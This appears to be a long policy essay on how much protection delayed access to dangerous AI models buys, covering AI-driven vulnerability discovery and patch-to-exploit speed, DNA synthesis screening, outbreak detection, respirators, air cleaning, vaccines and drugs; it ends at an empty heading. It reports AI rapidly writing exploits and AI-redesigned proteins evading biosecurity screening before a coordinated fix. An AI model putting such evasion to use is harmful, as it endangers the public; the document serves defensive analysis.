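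In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla examined public records of software flaws and found no strong evidence that programs were running out of them. He therefore doubted that finding and publishing flaws was worthwhile, since publication also helps attackers. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter were more hopeful in *Milk or Wine* (2006), finding that people reported fewer flaws over time in the oldest code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Yet Anthropic reports that Mythos has since found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

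RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the software's makers when attackers began using them. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before someone publicly disclosed its flaw. Outsiders found and disclosed only about 6 per cent of the flaws in a typical collection within a year. So little overlap between the flaws different people find suggests either that software contains many flaws or that people look in different places.

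In 2026 attackers and defenders can use similar models, so the flaws they find may overlap much more than before. If those models tend to find the same flaws, fixing those flaws protects against many of the attacks that people would make with the models, even if thousands of other flaws remain. Torvalds's complaint about duplicate reports is some evidence that the models do find the same flaws. In the ledger, 1,654 of 7,349 entries are duplicates, although some may be flaws that Claude found twice.

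OpenAI's Linux run could have given a better measurement, but accounts of it differ. Help Net Security reports that by the end of the ten-day project, maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws and written patches for another 43, while people were publicly discussing 299 more. Hackaday instead describes these as other flaws, which OpenAI had not found. If Help Net Security is right, within days others also knew of up to 43 per cent of the flaws OpenAI found, though some may have learned of them from OpenAI's reports. If Hackaday is right, the kernel has many more flaws than OpenAI found.

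Even if defenders fixed every flaw one model could find, a better model might find more. Mozilla's tenfold increase came from replacing one Claude model with another. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports OpenAI's claim that its model produced 948 exploits, compared with 24 by the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber. Programmers also keep adding code, which can contain new flaws.

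Severe flaws may still become rare in a small, carefully maintained program. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that, of all the flaws curl has published since 2021, its developers rated only three high and none critical. They fixed one of those three in October 2026, along with 21 less serious flaws. Curl seems to have many minor flaws but few serious ones. Linux is a much harder case. Its kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, compared with the 178,000 that Mythos had to examine in curl, and OpenAI found its 948 exploitable flaws by searching only about 7 per cent of the kernel.

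### From patch to exploit

Attackers can work out which flaw a patch fixes by comparing the program before and after the patch. This used to take skill and often days or weeks. The Atlantic Council reports that Mythos turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each.

Attackers may need only a vague description of a flaw to exploit it with an AI model. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, posted a patch for other programmers to review, correcting a flaw that could let a visitor read private files on a web server. Willison (2026) quotes his account that strangers began probing his website for this kind of flaw about ten minutes later. Automated programs try such attacks on websites all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. But Madhavapeddy also tested how easily an AI model could write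 the exploit. tl;dr sec reports that Claude Fable refused to help him, so he used the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, which wrote it in under a minute from a vague description.

Hellekson says that attackers now start exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before it is disclosed, and that this was already true before Mythos. This suggests that keeping a flaw secret for 90 days often fails to keep it from attackers. The figure includes flaws that attackers found first, so it does not measure how quickly they turn a patch into an exploit.

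Releasing a patch can expose people who are slow to install it, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. If attackers need one day to write an exploit and a hospital needs 40 to install the patch, the hospital is open to attack for 39 days through a flaw that criminals might never have found by themselves. A hospital that never installs the patch may be worse off than if nobody had discovered the flaw. Defenders with early access to a powerful model release many more patches, so everyone else has more patches to install before attackers can exploit the flaws.

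The gap is hardest to avoid in open-source software, where the patch is usually public before most users can install it. Since 26 October, curl's developers have handled flaws of low and medium severity in public from the start. Stenberg admits this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them, but hopes more people will help with the work. The developers still keep serious flaws private, and before the October release they warned the main Linux distributors and their paying customers.

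### What the extra months achieved

By early September, roughly when attackers could get an open-weight model comparable to Mythos, the large software companies had gained the most. They could use Mythos to find flaws in their own code, then fix them and send updates directly to users. For Mozilla, φ may have been close to 1, though no published count shows how many of those flaws attackers would have found.

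Volunteer projects gained much less. By early September their maintainers had patched 421 of the flaws found in Anthropic's scan. If a fix takes three to five months to be written and installed, most of the flaws reported after early June were probably still open on users' machines. Anthropic had reported only about 1,600 flaws by then. At the autumn's pace, an extra month would have allowed roughly 100 more patches, in a month when Anthropic reported well over 1,000 new flaws.

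It is too early to tell how many attacks the repairs prevented. In an August interview with Open Source Security (2026), Garrity noted that newly recorded flaws had risen sharply in the first half of the year, while the number that attackers exploited had not grown from the year before. He takes this as a sign of exaggeration. But his data end before GLM-5.3 appeared, so they don't cover the period when attackers had an open-weight model closer to Mythos.

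Industrial equipment probably gained the least from the delay. A large American power company asked Stenberg in 2026 to update an old copy of curl's library that its security scanner had found on a Windows computer. He couldn't, because another program had installed the file and only that program's maker could safely replace it. The company first had to identify that program. Control devices in factories and power stations may have similar parts built in, and operators often need to wait for a planned shutdown to change them. Five months is too short for much of this work, but long enough to list the old devices and disconnect those that don't need to be online.

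## Blocking and detecting biological attacks

A software patch protects a computer as soon as its owner installs it. People are harder to protect, because masks, clean air and vaccines have to reach billions of them. Before those measures reach everyone, companies that make DNA can refuse to supply someone who appears to be building a dangerous virus, and health authorities can look for new outbreaks while they are still small.

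### Checking orders for DNA

Most laboratories order long pieces of DNA from companies, which make them from a sequence the laboratory sends. Synthesis screening means checking the order and the customer before making the DNA. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how his company and others compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a worrying match, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

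DNA screening can still work after a dangerous AI model has spread, because a novice with the model would still need to obtain the DNA. The price of that DNA is no longer a barrier. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives the example of a virus that scientists first built from scratch in 2002. The genetic material cost $300,000 then and would cost less than $1,000 now.

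Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, wrote the guide. With research partners, they compared screening with more than 200 other points at which someone might interrupt a biological attack, and found none as promising. Buying a pipette reveals almost nothing about a person's plans, but the DNA sequence they order can show that they want part of a dangerous virus. The guide presents screening as a way to buy time, since vaccines and protective equipment will take years to deploy.

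Checking the sequence costs very little because free software can do it, but checking the customer costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check, which was at least as accurate, cost $1.18. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so a human check would add 7 to 20 per cent to the cost of a new customer's first order, and an AI-assisted check would add less than 2 per cent.

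### Who screens without a law

Many of the largest companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen orders voluntarily. *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*, a page from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives their share of the world market as about 80 per cent, which leaves roughly one order in five unscreened. The share of companies that screen may well be lower, because the members include some of the largest. IFP counts about 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, a third in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 per cent in the EU.

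A company that screens orders pays for the checks and sometimes turns away a paying customer, but everyone benefits. Gammack worries that competitors that skip the checks will win the orders. IFP reports that when researchers tested the industry, some companies that claimed to screen did not screen well enough.

Sentinel Bio's staff and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande modelled how much protection partial screening gives. They found that it achieves almost nothing until more than half of companies take part, after which the benefit rises quickly. A simplified version shows why. Let c be the share of companies that screen, e the share of dangerous orders that screening catches, and s the chance that a refusal ends the attempt, because the attacker gives up or the police find him. If he chooses companies at random and otherwise keeps trying, the chance that he eventually succeeds is

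(1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − s))

Suppose an attacker keeps placing orders until one is filled or he is stopped. If companies that screen catch 90 per cent of his orders, and each caught order has a 50 per cent chance of getting him stopped, he succeeds 78 per cent of the time when 40 per cent of companies screen and 44 per cent of the time when 80 per cent do. Raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent lowers his chance of success by only 5 percentage points, but raising it from 80 to 90 per cent lowers it by 12. If caught orders never get him stopped, he eventually succeeds unless every company screens and catches every order. Companies therefore also need to report suspicious orders, and the police need to investigate them.

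IFP also hopes that screening will deter people from attempting attacks. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars those were. The comparison is probably too optimistic when an attacker expects to die. A car thief also takes the risk again with every car, while an attacker may need only a few orders.

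### The law at the end of 2026

The American government published voluntary screening guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 it told researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from companies that screen, but it accepted the companies' word that they did. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace this framework. They published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after his deadline, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out.

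Under the new policy, researchers with federal funding must buy from certified suppliers. The standards agency NIST will write the screening standards and test whether suppliers meet them. Suppliers have to check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

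The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. A machine must not run any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This applies only to new machines, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange older ones, but the policy doesn't require it. Few laboratories have such machines yet, so building in the checks now would be much cheaper than adding them to thousands of machines later.

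The policy takes full effect in October 2027, 29 months after Trump's order. Even that date depends on NIST, which has a great deal to do in under a year and no guaranteed funding for it. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could close this gap. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) explains that the Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to make DNA companies screen both orders and customers. Congress had passed neither bill by mid-November. NTI wants a combined law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027, and would give the department a year to write the rules. Even on that schedule, the rules would arrive in 2028 at the earliest.

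The bills have support from scientists, former officials and the heads of several AI companies, who called for mandatory screening in a June 2026 letter reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). As ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* observes, most of the cost would fall on DNA companies, so the AI companies were asking for rules that would cost them little.

The EU and Britain were also moving towards compulsory screening in 2026. The EU's Biotech Act mostly loosens regulation but includes screening as a security measure. The British government issued voluntary guidance in 2024 and has since made mandatory screening a priority. But IFP wrote in June that governments had not yet put any such mandates into effect. It cites a British cost-benefit analysis estimating that every £1 spent on mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits from preventing pandemics.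 That figure depends heavily on how likely an attack is, which nobody can measure well.

American rules can affect foreign companies too. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that suppliers abroad may adopt screening to keep their American customers. IFP knows of at least one German supplier that switched to a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. This incentive is weaker for a Chinese company that sells mainly within China.

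### A patch for biological screening

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, asked whether AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software no longer recognised them. Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* lists a first internal report dated 27 October 2023. Thousands of redesigned sequences got past the software. AI Magazine's *How Microsoft Used AI to Uncover Flaws in Biosecurity Tech* reports that Microsoft and DNA companies then worked together for ten months to develop and install a fix. The researchers published their results in *Science* in October 2025, nearly two years after the first report, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025).

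This was coordinated disclosure, as practised with software flaws, but the usual 90 days would have run out long before the repair was ready. With most software patches, every hospital has to update its own machines. Companies that screen can share a small number of tools, so updating one tool can protect many of them, though it does nothing about companies that don't screen.

The weakness may have been less dangerous than it looked, because redesigned versions of harmless proteins did not reliably keep working in a later laboratory experiment. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, then gave four of the repaired tools a harder test. Two handled it without further changes, and the other two did better after an upgrade.

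All four tools still rely on similarity to known threats. Wittmann and colleagues warn that the tools would fail if AI could design working proteins that barely resembled anything in the databases. Screening software would then have to predict what a sequence does, and no such software is ready for routine use. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a 2026 research plan, proposes starting with toxins because their functions are easier to predict than those of whole pathogens.

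Experts disagree about how long current DNA synthesis screening will remain effective. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which describes a free screening system that also works in benchtop machines, suggests that screening could prevent widespread access to pandemic viruses for many years before better protein design weakens it. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, who have promoted screening for years, are less confident. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they say that screening could become less robust than they had hoped and that they would change their priorities if it did.

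### Finding an unknown virus

If an attacker gets the materials, the next chance to limit the harm comes when the first people fall ill. An ordinary laboratory test looks for a sequence its designers chose in advance, so it can miss a new virus. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Software compares the fragments with known organisms and can pick out a distant relative of a known virus or a new sequence that becomes more common every week.

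Hospitals are a good place to start looking for a new virus, because sick patients usually carry a lot of it. But doctors notice a new disease only when enough people become seriously ill. In December 2019, laboratories in China found the new coronavirus by sequencing all the genetic material in fluid from patients' lungs, by which time it had already been spreading for weeks. The delay can be longer when a virus takes years to cause symptoms, as with HIV, which spread for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981.

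Wastewater monitoring covers people who feel well, and a single sample can cover a whole city, but bacteria and harmless viruses make up nearly all the genetic material in wastewater. SecureBio Detection, an American project formerly called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, has worked with universities to sequence wastewater from several cities. Its researchers used four earlier studies to estimate what share of the genetic fragments in a sample would come from the coronavirus if 1 per cent of local people caught it in a week. The estimates ranged from less than one in a billion to about two in ten million, probably in large part because the laboratories had prepared their samples differently.

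Suppose a laboratory reads a billion fragments a week and needs ten from a new virus to recognise it. If two in every ten million fragments come from the virus when 1 per cent of people catch it in a week, the laboratory would find 200 at that infection rate. It would find ten when only one person in 2,000 catches the virus in a week, which is 500 new infections in a city of a million. If the virus's share at the 1 per cent rate were instead one in a billion, the laboratory would not find ten until 10 per cent of the city caught the virus in a single week, far too late to be useful.

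At an assumed price of $1,000 per billion fragments, sequencing samples from 100 cities every week would cost $5.2 million a year, excluding staff and transport. Better sample preparation could therefore save more than cheaper sequencing.

Nasal swabs contain a larger share of viral material, but each covers only one person. If one person in 2,000 carries the virus, a project needs about 1,400 swabs for an even chance of including an infected person. If one in 100 does, it needs only 69. Laboratories can save money by mixing many swabs and sequencing them together, as SecureBio Detection has done with swabs from volunteers.

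Testing travellers can reveal an outbreak in a country that does little testing itself. The CDC, the American public health agency, began collecting swabs from volunteers at airports in 2021, and later added wastewater from aircraft. In its first months, the programme found one new coronavirus variant a week before anyone else in the United States reported it, and another about six weeks before. The laboratories already had a test for the coronavirus, though, so an entirely new virus would have been harder to find.

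### What a week's warning is worth

An outbreak that doubles every d days grows in a week by a factor of

2^(7/d)

An outbreak that doubles every three and a half days quadruples in a week. Suppose doctors would notice it once 40,000 people had caught the virus, and sequencing finds it a week earlier, at 10,000. If the authorities respond equally quickly in both cases, and their measures make the outbreak shrink at the same rate, the earlier warning also cuts total infections to a quarter. Contact tracers may manage 10,000 cases but not 40,000, which would make the reduction larger still. With a doubling time of two weeks, a week's warning would cut infections by only about 30 per cent.

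The warning is much less useful if the response fails to stop the spread. The virus may then infect nearly as many people, each about a week later. Even so, a vaccine that arrives a fixed number of days after detection would be available before the outbreak had grown fourfold.

Funders can use the same arithmetic to decide how to spend money. Reading four times as many fragments detects an outbreak at a quarter of the size, which is a week earlier if infections double every three and a half days. Cutting the time from sample to result from ten days to three also gains a week, and is probably cheaper. If infections double every week, the extra sequencing would gain two weeks but the faster results still only one, so a network looking for slow, silent viruses benefits more from extra sequencing.

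### What could be working by 2031

The October 2027 date in the table comes from the American government, and the 2030 date is Sentinel Bio's target for getting more than 80 per cent of companies to screen. The other timings are rough judgements.

| Measure | Within one year | Within three years | Within five years | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for federally funded American laboratories | In full force by October 2027, if NIST is on time | Routine | Routine, unless a president cancels it | Money for NIST |
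| Screening of all American orders | Unlikely | Possible if Congress acts in 2027 | Likely if it does | Law |
| Screening by over 80 per cent of companies worldwide | No | Possible by the 2030 target, if China and the EU act soon | More likely | Law |
| Checks built into benchtop machines | Some new machines | Most new machines | Many older machines replaced | Law and too few staff |
| Screening that predicts function | Trials | Perhaps for toxins | Uncertain for whole pathogens | Technology |
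| Sequencing wastewater and travellers | More cities and airports | National networks in rich countries | Many international travel hubs | Money |

Screening for federally funded laboratories is the defence for which a few extra months of delay in access to dangerous AI models would be easiest to use, because the policy takes full effect on a fixed date that doesn't depend on what attackers do. If an AI model that could help novices would otherwise become widely available in May 2027, a five-month delay would cover the whole period before the policy takes full effect in October 2027. For that defence, φ would be close to 1 until then.

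Extra months help the other measures less predictably. Congress might use the time to pass a law, or it might do nothing until there is an attack. A detection network could expand within months if someone paid for it, because laboratories can already do the sequencing. Function-based screening is the hardest to speed up with money or laws. Better AI models make redesigned proteins harder to recognise, but they may also help software predict what those proteins do.

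## Protective equipment, clean air, vaccines and drugs

After health authorities detect an outbreak, it keeps spreading until enough people stop breathing in the virus or become immune to it. Respirators and clean air keep any airborne virus out of people's lungs. Vaccines and most antiviral drugs have to match the virus, so scientists can't finish them until they have identified it.

### How well respirators protect

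A respirator's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside the mask divided by the concentration inside. With a factor of 100, the wearer breathes in one of every 100 particles in the surrounding air. Elastomeric respirators have a flexible, reusable facepiece and replaceable filters. Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security (2025) estimates that each can replace hundreds of disposable masks. The table gives the estimates from *The Four Pillars*, an essay on defences against engineered pathogens.

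| Equipment | Protection factor | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Less than 10 | $0.05–$0.10 |
| Disposable N95 respirator | 10–100 | $0.50–$1 |
| Half-face elastomeric respirator | 100 to over 1,000 | $20–$80 |
| Powered respirator, which blows filtered air over the face | About 10,000 | $600–$2,500 |

Some experts think these figures overstate the protection that the cheaper equipment gives. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) cites tests in which correctly worn N95 respirators blocked 79 to 90 per cent of coronavirus particles, which reduces exposure by a factor of only 5 to 10. It also argues that most people would get a factor below 10 from an elastomeric respirator, because it needs a fit test that nobody could give to millions of workers in an emergency. American workplace rules assume a factor of 10 for half-face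 respirators even after a fit test, though regulators chose that figure to be cautious.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on who is right. Suppose that without protection a worker would inhale n infectious doses, where one dose is enough to infect 63 per cent of people. With a protection factor of F, the chance of infection is

1 − e^(−n/F)

If the worker would inhale one dose per shift without protection, the chance of infection in that shift is 9.5 per cent with a protection factor of 10 and 1 per cent with a factor of 100. Over 100 shifts, infection is almost certain with a factor of 10 and has a 63 per cent chance with a factor of 100.

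*The Four Pillars* therefore relies on infected people wearing respirators too. If their respirators also remove 99 per cent of the virus they breathe out, the two respirators together cut exposure by a factor of 10,000, and the risk over 100 shifts falls to 1 per cent. Older elastomeric respirators don't filter exhaled air, but some newer ones do.

Gopal and colleagues would rather improve the powered respirator, which pumps in clean air so that any leak blows outwards and the wearer needs no fit test. Current models are expensive, noisy and often uncomfortable. Gopal and colleagues want one that costs about $200, leaves the face visible, and is comfortable enough to wear all day for months. Even a very good respirator protects people only while they wear it. If a worker takes off a respirator with a protection factor of 10,000 for five minutes of an eight-hour shift, in equally contaminated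 air, the average protection factor for the shift falls to about 95. Workers therefore also need somewhere safe to eat and drink.

### Respirators for essential workers

In a very deadly pandemic, most people could stay at home for a while, but only if others kept supplying food, water and power. Esvelt estimates that about 34 million Americans, just over 10 per cent, do this kind of work or work in healthcare. *The Four Pillars* gives a range of 12 to 45 million. Gopal and colleagues would give respirators first to food, water, power and police workers, then to the people who make their equipment and spare parts. They put healthcare workers after both groups if respirators are short, reasoning that many patients would die without care but society would not collapse. But they concede that a lack of medical care might discourage other essential workers from taking risks.

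Disposable respirators would run out quickly. *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, puts the American national stockpile in 2022 at about 540 million N95s, enough to give 50 million essential workers one a day for less than 11 days. Supplying them for six months would take about 9 billion. Fifty million reusable elastomeric respirators, at $20 to $40 each, would cost $1 billion to $2 billion. In storage, the facepieces often last ten years and the filters five.

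Factories could not make N95 respirators quickly enough to end the shortage in 2020. Fechter-Leggett, Fedan and colleagues, in *Estimated N95 Respirator Needs for Nonhealthcare Essential Workers in the United States*, note that the CDC at first reserved N95s for healthcare and did not recommend them for other essential workers until May 2021, more than a year into the pandemic.

*The Four Pillars* suggests that the United States could stockpile 30 million elastomeric respirators by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million. That is under $17 each, which is less than most cost now and leaves little for delivery. The date also looks optimistic given government budgets. Total funding for the national stockpile falls from $980 million in 2025 to a proposed $750 million in 2026, according to the *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) from ASPR, which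 runs the stockpile. At FAS's estimate of $3 per worker per year, respirators for 50 million people would use a fifth of the proposed 2026 funding.

Canada's stockpile of protective equipment has been both too small and too large. Before Covid, its public health agency threw away 8.8 million masks to save about $900,000 a year in storage, according to Western Standard's *Ottawa still paying millions to store expired pandemic supplies as stockpile shrinks*. By 2026 it held 162.5 million N95s against a target of 6 million, according to an audit reported in Rebel News' *Public Health Agency wrote off $331 million in supplies* (2026). The auditor expected about three-quarters of the agency's protective equipment to expire by March 2027. A government can avoid this waste by supplying hospitals from the stockpile and continually replacing what they use. BlueDot's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy*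 proposes a two-to-three-year campaign to get one country to build such a stockpile.

FAS proposes that employers keep one reusable respirator per essential worker at the workplace, which would also solve much of the delivery problem. New designs are being approved faster. The average application took 65 days from mid-May 2025 onward, down from 100 in 2024, according to the American Medical Manufacturers Association, a trade group, which credits the reversal of planned staff cuts (AMMA, 2026). A standard for respirators for the general public was still unfinished in summer 2026, according to an agenda from the National Academies (2026). With funding and a buyer, a rich country could probably equip its essential workers by 2029.

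### Ventilation and filters

People infect each other through the air mainly indoors, where the virus builds up. Ventilation replaces the air with outdoor air, and filters trap the particles that carry the virus. Engineers measure both in air changes per hour, meaning how many times an hour clean air equal to the room's volume flows in. In a well-mixed room with a steady source of virus, the concentration settles at a level proportional to

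1 / (air changes per hour)

if few particles settle or become harmless by themselves. Raising the rate from two to six therefore removes two-thirds of the virus.

The CDC recommends at least five air changes an hour. A 2023 American engineering standard sets a higher target for outbreaks of 20 litres of clean air per second for each person in a classroom. For 30 people in a room of 180 cubic metres, that is 12 air changes an hour. Portable filters costing a few hundred dollars each can supply much of this without building work, but teachers often turn noisy ones off.

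In a Covid ward at a Cambridge hospital, researchers found the virus in the air on all five days before they switched on portable filters and on none of the five days with the filters running. They did not show that fewer people became infected. Filtering the air also does little for someone face to face with a coughing patient, because that person breathes in the virus before it mixes with the rest of the air. Wealthy countries could put portable filters in most clinics and schools within about two years, but rebuilding ventilation systems will take decades.

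### Far-UVC light

Ultraviolet light inactivates viruses and bacteria by damaging their genetic material and proteins. Ordinary germicidal lamps can hurt skin and eyes, so they have to shine above head height or inside ducts. Far-UVC light has a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometres, which proteins absorb strongly. Esvelt explains that the outermost layer of skin and the tear film absorb most of it before it reaches living cells. Viruses are too small to have such a protective layer, so the lamps can treat the air while people are in the room.

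*Exploring Far-UVC*, a summary of a 266-page review, cites a laboratory test in which the lamps cleaned the air as well as 184 air changes an hour would. Hospital operating theatres need only 20. The room-sized test chamber already had three ordinary air changes an hour, so adding the light reduced the concentration of released bacteria by about 98.4 per cent. Other researchers tested far-UVC in a working room where staff at Columbia University cleaned mouse cages, and found that it reduced infectious mouse norovirus in the air by more than 99 per cent.

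Neither experiment measured whether people fell ill less often. Trials of other ultraviolet lamps suggest the benefit may be smaller, because people also catch infections in places without lamps. In 1941, measles spread much less in Philadelphia classrooms with ultraviolet lamps than in those without, but later school trials found little effect. A randomised trial in four South Australian care homes, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, put lamps in shared areas. It found no clear reduction in its main measure of respiratory infections, though a secondary analysis found about 12 per cent fewer infections a week.

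Regulators also have to decide how much far-UVC people can safely receive. According to Esvelt, every 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre reduces airborne pathogens by about 90 per cent. When he wrote in 2022, an American body allowed 478 millijoules per square centimetre a day on the skin, while an international one allowed only 23. Lamps that spread the daily dose over eight hours would achieve a 90 per cent reduction in one to two minutes at the American limit, but would take 21 to 42 minutes at the international one, during which a fast-spreading virus could infect many people.

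The few studies in animals and volunteers had found no serious harm, but Esvelt wanted larger ones before the limits were raised. The lamps also produce ozone, which can irritate the lungs and react with other chemicals in the air. Blueprint Biosecurity's *Blueprint for Far-UVC* (2025) recommends more research on biological effects, air quality, how best to install the lamps, and how well they work in real buildings.

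Cost is another obstacle. Esvelt estimated that far-UVC would cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for 100 square metres at 2022 prices. He hoped that LEDs would eventually be much cheaper, but their efficiency would first have to rise at least fiftyfold. Hospitals might use far-UVC widely by the early 2030s if trials go well, but most homes and offices will have to wait for cheaper lamps.

### Glycol vapours

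Companies use triethylene glycol to dry natural gas, and theatres use it to make fog. As a thin vapour, it condenses on airborne droplets and damages the microbes inside. *The Four Pillars* estimates that the United States already produces enough to treat all its industrial floor space continuously, plus some homes. In an emergency, people could therefore spread it through existing buildings much faster than they could install lamps.

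In the 1940s, American researchers reported far fewer respiratory infections in children's wards with glycol vapour than in wards without it. Those trials were small, and the vapour works less well when the air is very dry or very damp. *The Four Pillars* considers the chemical extremely safe to breathe but asks for more studies. Much of the safety evidence comes from healthy adults or animals, so it doesn't show whether babies and people with asthma could safely breathe the vapour for months. Good trials could answer this by about 2029, after which governments could plan for emergency use.

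### From sequence to vaccine

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer 65 days later, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days after the sequence was published. No vaccine against a new virus had ever been developed so quickly. Gopal and colleagues report that Covid vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 2021 alone, but took 586 days to develop and deliver to a billion people.

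The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have vaccines ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a new threat. Pfizer's final Covid vaccine trial alone took 105 days from its first participant to its first results, so faster laboratory work would not be enough to meet that target. Regulators would have to rely partly on evidence from before the outbreak, such as safety data from earlier vaccines of the same design, and use early antibody results to judge whether the new vaccine is likely to work.

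Much of the work therefore has to happen in advance. Researchers can develop and test a prototype vaccine for one member of a virus family, then adapt it when a related virus appears. The Covid vaccines benefited from years of work on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Hospitals can agree on trial plans and recruit staff before they need them. Britain's RECOVERY trial, built into ordinary hospital care, showed within three months that a cheap steroid reduced deaths among the sickest Covid patients. Manufacturers need factories that already make other products, because nobody can build and staff a new factory in 100 days.

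The 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda showed how incomplete these preparations are. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) reports urgent calls for vaccine proposals after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency in May. The Ebola vaccines already licensed target a different virus in the same family.

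According to the same progress report, a University of Cambridge vaccine is the first designed entirely by AI, and its designers intend it to protect against whole families of viruses. Only trials can show whether it does. Britain has also opened a Moderna factory and innovation centre at Harwell, and counts £606 million a year of health research funding towards the 100 Days Mission. If funding continues, developing a vaccine within 100 days might be realistic by about 2030 for a few well-studied virus families. A vaccine for an unfamiliar virus would probably take longer.

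### Whether 100 days is fast enough

Esvelt argues that even a 100-day vaccine would come too late for a fast-spreading virus. He points to the Omicron variant, which infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe within 100 days of 11 November 2021. He says South African scientists sequenced the variant on that date, but they had only begun collecting the samples around then, so counting 100 days from sequencing would include even more infections. A terrorist could make a virus spread faster still by releasing it in several airports, and might also release several viruses at once or alter one to evade existing vaccines and drugs.

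If infections double every d days, the time they take to grow from I₀ to I is

d × log₂(I/I₀)

If a virus initially infected 1,000 people and the number of infections doubled every three days, it would reach 83 million people, a quarter of the American population, in 49 days. A release that initially infected 10,000 people would reach the same number in 39 days.

One reply to Esvelt is that people would be more cautious than they were during Omicron. By then many had some immunity, most cases were mild and governments had dropped many restrictions. A virus that killed a third of its victims would keep far more people at home. If that slowed the doubling time to a week, 1,000 infections would take 114 days to reach a quarter of the population, and the first vaccines might arrive in time. With 10,000 initial infections it would take only 91 days, so the vaccine could still come too late if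 the virus were released at many sites. Manufacturing and delivering the doses would take more time, and the American government's goal is to have vaccines widely available within 130 days of sequencing a virus.

A late vaccine can still save many people, as the Covid vaccines did after the first waves. It can also end a lockdown that nobody could maintain for years. Esvelt supports faster vaccine production and trials but would not rely on them as the main defence. His argument best supports buying respirators first, because they can protect essential workers on the first day and slow the virus while scientists make a vaccine.

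### Drugs and lost funding

A broad-spectrum antiviral drug acts on something that many viruses share, such as the enzyme that copies their genetic material, or on something they need in the patient's cells. Doctors can therefore try it against a new virus before anyone has made a drug specifically for that virus. Remdesivir, which scientists had already tested against Ebola, received emergency authorisation for Covid in the United States 111 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published, but its benefits were modest and at first patients had to receive it by drip in hospital. Paxlovid, a more effective pill, took almost two years, even though Pfizer started from a compound it had made after the 2003 SARS outbreak.

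No antiviral works against every virus, and a drug that interferes with the patient's own cells can have serious side effects. Developers could have drugs for several virus families in the 2030s, but they need buyers for medicines that may go unused for decades.

The United States has cut some programmes meant to provide such vaccines and drugs. In 2025 the health department ended grants to centres developing antivirals against pandemic threats, and that August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. mRNA vaccines are among the quickest to adapt to a new virus, because a factory can change the genetic sequence and keep most of the process the same.

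In ASPR's budget, funding for BARDA, the agency that pays for late-stage development, falls from $2.15 billion in 2025 to a proposed $1.78 billion in 2026. Proposed spending on early research at the National Institutes of Health rose, so the total for such work stayed at about $6.7 billion. ASPR estimates that federal health agencies need $66.9 billion over five years, twice what they would get if funding stayed at the 2026 level. The agencies did not weigh these estimates against other uses of the money, so the estimates reflect what preparedness would ideally include.

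### Defences against any virus

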